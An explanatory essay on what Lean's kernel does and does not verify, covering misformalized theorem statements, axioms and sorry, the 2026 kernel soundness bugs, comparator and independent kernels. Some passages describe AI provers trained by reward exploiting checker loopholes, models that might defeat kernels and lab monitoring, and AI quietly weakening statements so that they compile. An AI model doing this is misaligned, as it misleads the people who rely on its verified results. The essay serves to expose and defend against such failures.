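# Machine-checked proofs whose theorem statements may not say what was intended

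## What a proof assistant checks and what it takes as given

A proof assistant is a program that lets people write mathematics as code and checks every step of their proofs. There are many, including Automath, Mizar, Isabelle, HOL Light and Coq (now Rocq), but Lean is the most popular among mathematicians. Leonardo de Moura began work on it at Microsoft Research in 2013, and the *Introduction* to the official Lean Language Reference dates its first release to June 2014.

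Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where nobody can personally check every result their work depends on, so mathematicians rely on papers by people they know and journals they respect. A formal proof gives firmer grounds for accepting a result. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as a proof checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

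Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, which is the theorem as written in Lean's own language. It does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. A formal statement is called faithful if it has the intended meaning and a misformalization if it does not. A misformalization can still have a correct proof.

### How Lean represents statements and proofs

A theorem in Lean consists of the keyword `theorem`, a name, a colon, the statement, the symbol `:=`, and the proof, in that order. The first theorem in overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted*, an introduction for beginners, is called `two_eq_two`, and its statement is `2 = 2`. The statement and the proof are different objects, but mathematicians call both "the theorem" in conversation. This is harmless at a blackboard, but it causes serious confusion when a checked proof may belong to a statement that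 doesn't say what was intended.

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. In ordinary programming, a type is a kind of data, such as a whole number or text, and the compiler rejects a program that puts text where a number belongs. In Lean, "3 is odd" is also a type, and any object of that type is a proof that 3 is odd. Checking a proof means checking that an object has the type its author gave it.

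The lecture slides *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) define `odd n` to mean that n = 2k + 1 for some k. A proof of `odd 3` must supply a suitable k and evidence that it works. Lean accepts a proof that uses k = 1, because 2·1 + 1 = 3, but rejects one that uses k = 2, because 2·2 + 1 = 5.

Suppose de Moura had mistakenly written n = 2k in the definition. Lean would then reject every proof of `odd 3` and accept a proof of `odd 4`, with k = 2. Lean would still be working correctly, because 4 satisfies the definition as written, and the name `odd` has no meaning in Lean beyond its definition.

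Logical steps work in the same way as numbers. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Deducing Q from P and "P implies Q" therefore means applying that function to a proof of P, and *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* writes the whole proof as `fun f p => f p`. For serious mathematics, people rarely write these objects, called proof terms, by hand. They use tactics, which are commands such as "split this into cases" or "simplify", to build the term. The term refers to earlier lemmas by name and does not copy out their proofs.

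### The kernel

The finished term goes to the kernel, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects it. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logical language and check them for correctness. The kernel does no searching or guessing. According to the Lean Language Reference, bugs in tactics do not threaten Lean's soundness, because the kernel rejects any faulty term they produce.

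The origin of a proof therefore hardly matters once the kernel has accepted it, whether it came from a mathematician, a search program, or a language model after hundreds of failed attempts. The guarantee is only as good as the kernel, and kernels have had soundness bugs, which let them accept false statements as proved. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes one that the Lean team fixed in July.

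Lean's kernel checks the output of another part of Lean, the elaborator, not the text that the author typed. The elaborator expands the notation and fills in whatever the author left implicit. The Lean Language Reference's chapter *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that blue double check marks beside a theorem in the editor show that the kernel accepted a proof of the statement as elaborated, using the syntax and definitions in force in that file and its imports.

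### Axioms, sorry and mathlib

Proofs have to start somewhere, and a statement that Lean accepts without proof is an axiom. Lean's documentation lists three that ordinary mathematics relies on:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other count as equal.
- `Classical.choice`: from the bare fact that a type has at least one element, one may pick an element.
- `Quot.sound`: when one lumps related objects together, as a clock face lumps together 1:00 and 13:00, the related objects become equal.

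Few mathematicians would object to any of these, and their combined strength is well understood. Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, start from the known result that Lean's logic is equiconsistent with ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, plus infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sets too large for ZFC to prove that they exist. Equiconsistent means that if either system is free of contradiction, so is the other. They then prove the more precise result that Lean can prove a statement in second-order arithmetic, the language of whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, exactly when that extended set theory can. So moving a theorem about whole numbers into Lean does not change its standing, and someone who trusts modern set theory has little reason to object to Lean's logic.

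Authors can add their own axioms, and these need checking. If someone declares a hard lemma as an axiom and derives a famous theorem from it, the kernel accepts the derivation. They have proved only that the theorem holds if the lemma does, but the theorem's statement doesn't include that condition.

The most common extra axiom is `sorryAx`, which Lean uses when someone writes `sorry` in place of a proof. The axiom produces a proof of any statement, including false ones, and Lean carries on as though the missing proof were there. People routinely sketch a long argument, put `sorry` in the gaps, and fill them in later. Lean's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, a page from a collection of challenge problems, states the theorem and puts `sorry` where a solver's proof should go.

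Lean prints a warning on a theorem that contains `sorry`. A later theorem that uses that theorem but contains no `sorry` itself still gets the blue check marks, so a result can look complete while depending on a missing proof several files away. The command `#print axioms` exposes this by listing every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. If the list contains only the three standard axioms, the theorem does not depend on `sorry` or any other added axiom.

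A proof also starts from a library. Mathlib is Lean's shared, human-reviewed collection of definitions and theorems, which Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl split off from Lean's core library in 2017. According to Hales, it now has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines of code from more than 700 contributors. An author who needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality cites it from mathlib instead of proving it again.

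The kernel has checked mathlib's theorems, but it can check only that a definition is well formed, as the "odd" example showed. The reason to trust that mathlib defines a prime number or a continuous function in the usual way is that people reviewed these definitions, and many others have since built on them and would have noticed a mistake.

### From an intended statement to "checked in Lean"

By the time a newspaper or a company blog announces that a computer has verified a theorem, five things have usually come into existence, in roughly this order:

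1. The intended statement, what the mathematician means to claim, usually in ordinary language.
2. The formal statement, the theorem in Lean's language, along with every definition it uses.
3. The proof, which tactics turn into a term.
4. The kernel's verdict, accept or reject.
5. The public report, typically some version of "this theorem has been checked in Lean".

**The kernel takes a formal statement and a proof, and checks only whether the proof establishes that statement.** A person or an AI system translates the intended statement into Lean, and no program can certify the translation, because the intended statement is not in a formal language. A person or an organization then writes the report, which nearly always names the theorem in ordinary language, so readers come away thinking the kernel verified the intended statement and lose sight of the formal one it checked.

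*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by Kevin Buzzard on his Xena Project blog, gives a very small example of how the first of these steps goes wrong. Buzzard is a mathematician at Imperial College London who has done much to bring Lean to other mathematicians. The code in his example looks like a definition of Fermat's Last Theorem. Piece by piece, it reads as follows.

| Lean code | In words |
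| --- | --- |
| `import Mathlib` | Load the library. |
| `def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=` | Let this name stand for the following statement. `Prop` is the type of things that can be true or false. |
| `∀ a b c n : ℕ,` | For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, |
| `n ≥ 3 →` | if n is at least 3, then |
| `a^n + b^n ≠ c^n` | aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. |

This statement compiles, but it is false. In Lean the natural numbers ℕ include 0, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample, since 0 + 0 = 0. There are infinitely many others, such as a = 0 and b = c = 5 with n = 3, which gives 0 + 125 = 125. Fermat's claim was about positive whole numbers, and the Lean version omits the condition that a, b and c are positive. Many textbooks start the natural numbers at 1, and a reader who learned from one of those could look at the code for some time without noticing the error.

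Compiling shows only that the statement is well-formed. It is declared with `def`, so the kernel has no proof to check. The mistake is fairly harmless in the sense that anyone who tried to prove the false statement would fail, and sooner or later somebody would ask why.

A more harmful version restores the condition that a, b and c are not zero, but replaces `n ≥ 3` with `n = 3`. The statement is now true, but it covers only cubes and is much easier to prove than Fermat's Last Theorem. The *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint*, the plan for a large formalization project, lists this case as already proved in mathlib. The kernel would accept that proof under the name `FermatsLastTheorem`, and `#print axioms` would show no problem. Someone who read only the name and saw that the proof was accepted would believe that Lean had checked the whole theorem.

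Mathlib's version of Fermat's Last Theorem states that there is no solution in nonzero natural numbers. The same file defines a more general form, `FermatLastTheoremWith`, which applies to number systems other than ℕ, and a relaxed variant whose name differs by one apostrophe. The two are equivalent over the natural numbers. Over a field, such as the rational numbers, the relaxed form is trivially true, while the original form for the rationals is as hard as Fermat's Last Theorem itself. The file's comments explain how the two are related, but someone who sees only the definition's name in a theorem can't tell that an apostrophe can change the meaning this much.

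### Two questions about a machine-checked proof

These issues have long been known. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) imagined being handed computer files said to contain a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, asked how one could come to believe it, and split the problem into two parts.

The question "Is it a theorem?" is whether the files contain a derivation in the given formal system. A machine can answer this formal question, but we still have to decide whether to trust the machine. Pollack's answer was to recheck the proof with a simple, independent checker short enough for a person to read and understand.

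The question "What theorem is it?" is whether the derived statement has the meaning claimed for it. This is an informal question, and Pollack writes in the abstract that it ["has no technical answer"](). A person has to read the formal statement and judge whether it has that meaning.

Pollack remarked that discussions of the reliability of formal proof sometimes overlook this second question because they focus mostly on bugs in the checker.

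According to Pollack, a person needs to read only the formal statement, any outstanding assumptions, and the definitions that the statement uses directly or indirectly. Lemmas and definitions that occur only inside the proof can go unread, because the checker has already checked that they fit together. Pollack thought this reading was no harder than understanding what the theorem claims in an ordinary proof, which is also necessary for believing it. For Fermat, Pollack judged that the formal and informal statements did not differ significantly.

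Buzzard's example casts some doubt on that last point. The faulty version is easy to accept because it looks almost exactly like the informal theorem. Still, Pollack is right that the task is manageable for a statement this small. The Xena post says that any mathematician competent in Lean would spot the error, which seems fair for a statement built from whole numbers, addition and powers. For larger statements, Pollack hoped that a community would build shared libraries, check them independently and use them widely, until people could trust the definitions as well as the theorems. Mathlib is more or less that library for the mathematics it covers.

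Lean's developers make the same distinction. The Lean Language Reference separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and claims only that Lean checks the first. In the slides, de Moura calls the formal statement "the trust anchor" and leaves humans to read it and confirm that it says what they meant.

### Proofs faster than people can read them

For most of the history of proof assistants, people who wrote a formal statement worked with it for months or years before finishing the proof. They could still misformalize a statement, but they had plenty of time to notice the mistake. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and came to some 500,000 lines.

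Autoformalization, the translation of informal mathematics into formal code by an AI system, has removed that slow acquaintance. Hales dates its arrival as a practical tool to 2026. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. produced a formal proof of the prime number theorem, with humans stepping in whenever the AI got stuck. In January 2026 Josef Urban reported 130,000 lines of formal topology in two weeks. By September an AI system had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, in 13 million lines and 11 days. A person reading one line a second, without sleep, would need about five months to finish it. The next month OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, around 45% of them with Lean code, by the Xena post's count.

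*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) separates two jobs that are both called "autoformalization". In the first, people have already fixed a faithful formal statement, and the AI must find a proof that Lean accepts. In the second, the AI translates an entire text, including its definitions and statements, and must preserve the meaning throughout. The kernel can check whether the AI succeeded at the first job but not the second, because the AI may have changed a statement into something easier to prove, and the altered version will also compile.

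Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that humans wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal, and AI agents wrote the thousands of intermediate statements. An intermediate statement that didn't say what was intended could have wasted the agents' time, but it could not have made the final theorem wrong. Because an error in the goal statement could have, Anthropic also ran comparator, a Lean tool that checks a submitted proof against a fixed statement, to confirm that the goal matched mathlib's statement of the theorem.

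## How far the proof check itself can be trusted

The Xena post describes two common reactions to the Lean code in OpenAI's October papers. Some people think a paper that comes with Lean code must be correct. Others put little trust in a Lean check because Lean has had soundness bugs and AI systems exploit flaws in whatever scores them. The first group is mostly right on the narrow question of whether a proof establishes its formal statement, though much happened in the summer of 2026 to support the second group's concerns.

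Soundness bugs are serious because anything follows from a contradiction. Lean has a statement called `False`, which should have no proof. If a kernel accepts a proof of `False`, it can be made to accept a proof of any statement, so people usually demonstrate a soundness bug by proving `False`.

### A small kernel and its rivals

A small kernel contains less code that could be wrong. *Type Checking in Lean 4* gives a second reason for the design, which is that Lean can export finished proof terms for a separate program to check without relying on the rest of Lean. Pollack asked for this kind of independent rechecking in 1997.

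Chris Bailey wrote the main external checker, nanoda, in Rust, and Mario Carneiro wrote another, lean4lean, in Lean itself. An external checker helps only if it doesn't have the same bugs as the official kernel, and lean4lean is weaker than nanoda in this respect. Reservoir's *Lean-for-Lean*, the project's entry in Lean's package index, describes lean4lean as derived directly from the official kernel's C++ code, likely to share some of its bugs, and "not really an independent implementation".

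Many people have since written their own checkers. In late November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench, listed 36. Its tests include 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean rejected all of them, but nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one. The Lean team adds tests based on past bugs, so a perfect score is weaker evidence against undiscovered bugs than against known ones.

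### Getting around the kernel

A false or missing proof can also pass as checked when the kernel has no bug. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five sets of Lean problems used to test AI provers and described several ways this happens. The crudest is an injected axiom, where a problem file or one of its imports declares the statement the solver is supposed to prove as an axiom.

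The tactic `native_decide` poses a subtler risk. Some proofs require a long calculation, such as checking a property for every number up to a million. The kernel can do this, but slowly. With `native_decide`, Lean compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it, and adds the answer as an axiom. The proof then depends on Lean's whole compiler as well as the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that known compiler bugs have led to proofs of `False`.

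The Lean Language Reference treats this kind of calculation as generally trustworthy when a well-vetted tactic uses it. Since Lean 4.29.0, each calculation has its own axiom with `_native` in the name, which `#print axioms` shows. External checkers have no access to the compiler, so they cannot recheck these proofs.

A fault in the tactic `apply?`, which searches the library for a lemma that fits the current goal, affected published results. In older versions of Lean, the tactic could report success when no theorem had gone through the normal kernel check, without the usual warning about `sorry`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to this fault. One was for a problem in the benchmark miniF2F, and two, from the smaller 7B model, were for problems in PutnamBench. The fix came in version 4.20.0, which the Lean Language Reference's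 *Lean 4.20.0* (2025) dates to 2 June 2025.

Developers train such provers by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model whenever the checker reports success. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained this way to find and exploit any loophole that raises the reward. According to the LessWrong post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a model trained to defeat both Lean's kernel and a laboratory's monitoring could probably fool many humans too. Three bad proofs from one faulty search command are far less serious, but they are a reason not to trust a prover's success messages without further checks.

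### What comparator adds

The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, which is a sensible precaution whether or not AI systems intend to mislead. The manual recommends using comparator for such proofs.

Someone trusted first writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem statement with `sorry` where the proof should go. The other party submits a solution file. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where hostile code can do little damage, then exports the proof terms and checks them outside it. If the solution passes, three things hold:

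- The statement in the solution matches the one in the challenge, including every definition it uses directly or indirectly.
- Every kernel that the user selected accepts the proof.
- The proof uses only the permitted axioms.

This blocks injected axioms and `native_decide`. It also catches a program that inserts a theorem into Lean's records without sending it to the kernel, and a solution that redefines notation so that a familiar-looking formula means something else.

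Ammanamanchi and colleagues say comparator does not address the `apply?` fault because the fault lay below the level of tactics. This seems to conflict with the manual, which says comparator runs the exported proof through a kernel again. That check should reject a theorem that never had a valid proof.

Comparator protects only people who run it. The Xena post noted in November that AI-generated Lean code needs certain tests before anyone relies on it, and that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's October papers.

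### The soundness bugs of 2026

Other proof assistants have had kernel bugs too. In March 2026 de Moura wrote about seven in Rocq's kernel, which people had found with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the release notes for a version of 22 July, credits Patrick Hulin with finding a soundness bug in Lean with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Exploiting that bug required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had more direct ways of getting a bad proof accepted, and the bug did not affect comparator.

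The next bug was more alarming. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The official kernel accepted the "disproof", and so did a week-old copy of nanoda.

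Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it as issue 14576. The Lean team pushed a fix within an hour and released it the same day, in version 4.32.2. The release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), warn that the bug could also make comparator accept a false proof.

De Moura's postmortem explains how two kernels accepted the same false proof. The official kernel lacked a check on a complicated kind of data type. Nanoda made that check but lacked a different one, and the proof used both gaps. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was out about a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report. Lean4lean had the same gap as the official kernel because Carneiro had ported that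 part of the official kernel's code.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the Lean team look for more bugs with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. Nanoda caught every fault in the first batch. The release notes *Lean 4.33.0* (10 August 2026) list twelve kernel changes. Five fix soundness problems, a sixth fixes a possible one, and the rest are hardening or fixes with no known effect on soundness. Two of the five problems, including the Collatz bug, could affect people who ran comparator without an external kernel.

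Selsam then reported three more ways to prove `False`, found with OpenAI's internal models. The fixes first appeared in a patch release on 21 August (*Lean 4.33.1*, 2026), and version 4.34.0 included them in September along with further defensive checks. The table compares these three faults with the Collatz bug.

| Where the fault lay | First fixed | Did nanoda have it too? |
| --- | --- | --- |
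| The kernel's checks on nested data types (the Collatz bug) | 28 July | No, but an older version had a different fault that let the same proof through |
| The kernel's record of earlier comparisons | 21 August | No |
| The kernel's test for whether an expression is a proposition | 21 August | Yes |
| Memory management in Lean's runtime, the software that runs compiled Lean programs | 21 August | No |

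The third row is the worst kind of case for anyone relying on nanoda, because both programs had the same fault. The Lean team believes that lean4lean, the less independent checker, did not have it, which is a reason to run several checkers and not just the one that looks best.

The August patch also dealt with a weakness outside Lean's own code. Lean uses the GMP library for arithmetic on very large numbers, and older versions of GMP have bugs that can cause wrong results in Lean in rare cases. The official portable Linux releases had included one of those versions. Kernels that do not use GMP catch the resulting errors.

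According to the notes for *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), all three of Selsam's later faults needed deliberately constructed input and could not come from ordinary source code. They matter for proofs from an untrusted source, and a mathematician writing Lean by hand is very unlikely to hit such a bug by accident. This is less reassuring for AI-generated proofs, which are the untrusted source the notes refer to. The Collatz disproof was made with AI assistance, and AI systems helped to find most of the other bugs.

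### Whether more kernels help

Lawrence Paulson, who first developed the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that rechecking has been worth the effort. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case where an independent checker detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. The second checker also failed in the Collatz episode.

Paulson prefers Robin Milner's older design, in which theorems belong to a protected data type that only the rules of inference can create, so the system does not need to store proof terms. Paulson suggests that storing them as a safeguard can cause the very failures they are meant to guard against, and that they then don't help. Only systems with proof terms, Paulson observes, seem to need to put everything into the kernel. Paulson adds that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

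De Moura argues that Lean's kernel has to reject bad input on its own, in its own process, and that proof terms make this possible. Some people suggested restricting which programs can send material straight to the kernel, since the Collatz bug was reachable only that way. De Moura rejects this because an attacker could also write Lean's stored files directly or alter its memory.

Paulson may well be right about the historical record, and nanoda's successes since then came during deliberate bug hunts, not from a routine recheck that exposed a false theorem somebody believed. But the hunts are a fair test of whether a second kernel would catch a bad proof. Nanoda rejected most of the false proofs from the hunts, and the Collatz proof needed two separate bugs to succeed.

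The Lean team has since introduced con-leche, the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote both the program and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning a mathematical structure in which all of it is true. `False` is not true in any structure, so no programming mistake in the kernel can make it accept a proof of `False`, provided that the set theory is itself consistent.

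Con-leche still runs on Lean's compiler and runtime, and either could contain a bug. So Breitner used AI to translate it into another kernel, con-ron, written in Rust, and proved with a verification tool that the translation follows con-leche's checking algorithm. Lean's compiler and runtime are very unlikely to share a bug with Rust's. Some circularity remains because the official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche, but a bug would have to be both in that kernel and in that particular proof to do any harm.

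From version 4.35.0, the command `lake check --paranoid` rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. The main practical limit is project size. De Moura writes that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to the largest projects, one of which has passed 50 million lines. AI systems now produce proofs larger than any that humans wrote, and the best available check is hardest to run on these proofs, which need it most.

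### An error that every kernel accepts

The Lean Language Reference lists assumptions that remain even after comparator accepts a proof using several kernels: Lean's logic is sound, the sandbox is secure, comparator works correctly, and the kernels don't all share a bug. Engineers can make each of these assumptions safer with more work, as they did in 2026. The manual also lists the risk of human error or misleading presentation in the challenge file's theorem statement. Adding kernels doesn't reduce this risk, because every kernel receives the same formal statement.

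Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis wrote a deliberately misleading Lean version that replaced exact equality with a subtraction. Lean returns zero when a subtraction of natural numbers would go below zero, so 6 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfied the condition for every even number from 6 upward.

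Karazoupis used the standard definitions of arithmetic and primes, added no axioms and left no `sorry`. Comparator's public website ran six kernel checks on the proof, and all six correctly accepted it, because the proof did establish the formal statement. Karazoupis then checked 999,998 even numbers with exact arithmetic, and 3 + 3 gave the right total only for 6.

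## How a formal statement comes to say something else

Karazoupis's theorem was true and its proof was valid, but the theorem gives no reason to believe Goldbach's conjecture, because the conjecture doesn't follow from it. In general, a proof of a formal statement supports the intended statement only if the formal statement implies it.

Here, "F implies I" means that someone can derive I from F by a short argument, without in effect proving I from scratch. The textbook sense of "implies" is too weak for this purpose, because in that sense every statement implies any true statement. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, then 2 = 2 implies it, but this doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the conjecture is true.

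### What a proof or a disproof shows

| F compared with I | What a proof of F shows | What a disproof of F shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalent | I is true | I is false |
| Stronger (F implies I, but I does not imply F) | I is true | Nothing about I |
| Weaker (I implies F, but F does not imply I) | Part of I is true, possibly a trivial part | I is false |
| False, although I is true | No proof exists | The translation is wrong |
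| Vacuous (the hypotheses of F cannot all hold) | Nothing about I | No disproof exists |
| Unrelated | Nothing about I | Nothing about I |

The cases overlap a little, since a vacuous statement is also an extremely weak one. A faithful statement belongs in the first row. A statement stronger than the intended one is not strictly faithful, but a proof of it is still worth having.

Often a prover finds neither a proof nor a disproof, and it is hard to tell why. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) point out in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* that the prover may be too weak, or the translation may have made the problem harder or impossible. They think people are most likely to overlook the case where the translation is wrong, the prover succeeds, and nobody compares the final theorem with the original problem.

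*AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for the theory of machine learning, reports three false goals that survived several rounds of an AI agent's own review. One of them used a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve, which can fail if the curve both rises and falls. In each case the agent kept leaving `sorry` in the proof and proposing more drastic rewrites until a person found a counterexample to the statement. The paper recommends treating a `sorry` that won't go away as a reason to recheck the statement.

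A disproof is more informative. *FaithformBench* (2026) starts from reasoning steps that people have marked as valid, has an AI system formalize them, and counts a translation as unfaithful if a prover refutes it. This gives only a lower bound on the number of unfaithful translations, because a prover cannot refute a translation that is merely weaker than the original step. For the same reason, *Ground False*, an audit of formal mathematics benchmarks, counts false statements separately from unfaithful statements that are not false.

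### Functions that always return a value

A function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type, which is why 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers. Mathlib's definitions follow the same policy, and mathematicians call the results "junk values":

- 1/0 is 0.
- The integral of a function that has no integral is 0.
- The infimum of a set of natural numbers is its smallest element, but the infimum of the empty set is 0. So "the smallest even prime greater than 2 is less than 10" can come out true.

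The value of an expression can depend on the type of its numbers. In *Natural numbers*, an older page of Lean's manual, 5 − 10 gives −5 when the 5 is marked as an integer.

This often alarms newcomers. Boldt (2025), in *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions*, a thread on the Lean community's chat, asked whether someone could divide by zero deep inside a complicated proof without Lean reporting an error. They could, but it wouldn't make the proof invalid. The usual fake proofs of 1 = 0 cancel a factor that is actually zero. In Lean, the rule x/x = 1 requires a proof that x is not zero, so the fake proof fails at that step. Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, adds that at worst this is a slightly unusual division operator, and that it can't harm theorems that don't mention division.

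Lean's designers could have avoided junk values. Paulson describes systems where division takes a third argument, a proof that the divisor is not zero. This makes even simple formulas laborious. In the chat thread, Jireh Loreaux invited Boldt to try writing 1/(2/3 + 4/5) with such an operator, which requires showing that 2/3 + 4/5 is not zero before one can write the fraction. Paulson also describes systems whose logic keeps track of which expressions are defined, where x = x typically fails when x is undefined. With junk values, a rule such as (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c holds for every c, so one can use it without first checking that c is not zero.

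The experienced users who replied to Boldt said they had found every alternative worse in practice, but conceded that a reasonable-looking statement may not mean what it should. Boldt's example was a change-of-variables theorem stating that two integrals are equal without assuming that either exists. One might be 0 because it doesn't exist and the other because its value really is 0. Sébastien Gouëzel replied that the theorem just before it in mathlib rules this out, because it shows that one function is integrable exactly when the other is. This resolves the worry only for readers who know to look at that theorem.

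Junk values can also combine in ways that nobody planned. The Riemann zeta function ζ(s) is defined at every complex number except s = 1. The Riemann hypothesis says that every s with ζ(s) = 0 has real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. David Loeffler's first Lean version of the hypothesis did not exclude s = 1. Nobody knew what value Lean gave to ζ(1), because it came from a division by zero partway through the definition. If it had been 0, s = 1 would have been a counterexample, making the hypothesis as written trivially false.

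Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg spotted the problem. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, then showed by a long calculation that Lean's ζ(1) is ½(γ − log 4π), or about −0.98, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. The original statement was therefore right, but only because this value happened not to be 0, and mathlib's version now excludes s = 1. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which the value was 0 and an AI system announces a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis, in an incomprehensible, petabyte-long proof that essentially just shows ζ(1) = 0.

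### Goldbach's conjecture with a subtraction in it

Suppose someone writes Goldbach's conjecture in Lean by stating that subtracting both primes from the even number n leaves 0. The last two lines of this code are a complete proof of that statement.

```lean
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : Even n) (h2 : 2 < n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ n - (p + q) = 0 := by
  obtain ⟨p, hp, prime_p⟩ := Nat.exists_infinite_primes n
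  exact ⟨p, p, prime_p, prime_p, by omega⟩
```

On paper, n − (p + q) = 0 means the same as n = p + q. On Lean's natural numbers it also holds whenever p + q is larger than n. Here are three pairs of primes for n = 20:

| p and q | p + q | 20 − (p + q) in the integers | 20 − (p + q) in ℕ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 and 5 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 and 17 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 and 11 | 22 | −2 | 0 |

The formal statement therefore means only that some pair of primes adds up to at least n. This is easy to prove because there are arbitrarily large primes. If p is a prime that is at least n, then p + p is also at least n, and the subtraction gives 0. In the code, the line that starts with `obtain` gets such a prime from mathlib, and the last line supplies it twice and uses a tactic called `omega` for the arithmetic.

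Goldbach's conjecture implies this formal statement, since two primes that add up to exactly n also add up to at least n. The converse would require turning "at least" into "exactly", which is the whole difficulty of the conjecture. So the formal statement is weaker than the conjecture, and its proof amounts to Euclid's theorem that there is no largest prime. The proof never uses the hypothesis `h` that n is even, which is a clue that the formal statement doesn't say what was intended.

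Writing `n = p + q` or subtracting in the integers fixes the statement. Karazoupis's version subtracted in the opposite order, so it meant only that two primes add up to at most n.

### The wrong kind of number

Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a case in FormalMATH, a benchmark of 5,560 problems, where truncated subtraction makes a statement false. The problem defines M as the set of numbers a² + 1 and N as the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. This gives M = {2, 5, 10, 17, …} and N = {1, 2, 5, 10, 17, …}, so N contains every element of M and also 1.

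The Lean version uses natural-number arithmetic. When b is 1, 2 or 3, b² − 4b would be negative, so Lean replaces it with 0 and the formula gives 5. N becomes {5, 10, 17, …}, which omits 1 and 2. N is now contained in M, the reverse of the relation in the original problem.

Division on whole numbers rounds down, which causes similar trouble. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents Google DeepMind's collection of research problems stated in Lean, gives the example of 1/2 · 2, which equals 1 in the rational numbers and 0 in the natural numbers. Another problem that Ammanamanchi and colleagues discuss asks for the smallest whole number n with 1/2 < n/9. The answer is 5, but in the natural numbers 1/2 and 5/9 are both 0, so 5 doesn't satisfy the condition and the smallest number that does is 9.

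### Missing conditions and missing questions

A missing condition can make a theorem stronger if it belonged in the hypotheses, or weaker if it belonged in the conclusion.

Exercise 3.8 in Axler's linear algebra textbook concerns a linear map T from a finite-dimensional vector space V to another space. The task is to prove that V has a subspace U that T maps onto its entire range and that shares only the zero vector with the null space, the set of vectors that T sends to zero. The Lean version in ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate exercises, leaves out "finite-dimensional". The theorem is still true without this condition, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that it needs it. If U is a complement of the null space, every vector v in V is u + k, with u in U and k in the null space. Then T(v) = T(u), so T maps U onto its entire range. In infinite dimensions the axiom of choice guarantees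 that a complement exists, and Lean's standard axioms include choice.

The formal statement is therefore true and stronger than the exercise, so proving it proves the exercise. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe statements with missing hypotheses as weaker and easier to prove, which is backwards.

Other missing hypotheses make a statement false. In a 1991 olympiad problem, the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in the plane is coloured red, and the task is to prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. An early formal version in CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, omitted the condition that the points are distinct. If all 997 are in the same place, there is only one red point. *MathlibLemma* (2026) lists similar gaps in AI-written lemmas that human experts could not prove, such as a missing assumption that a set is nonempty or that a function is continuous.

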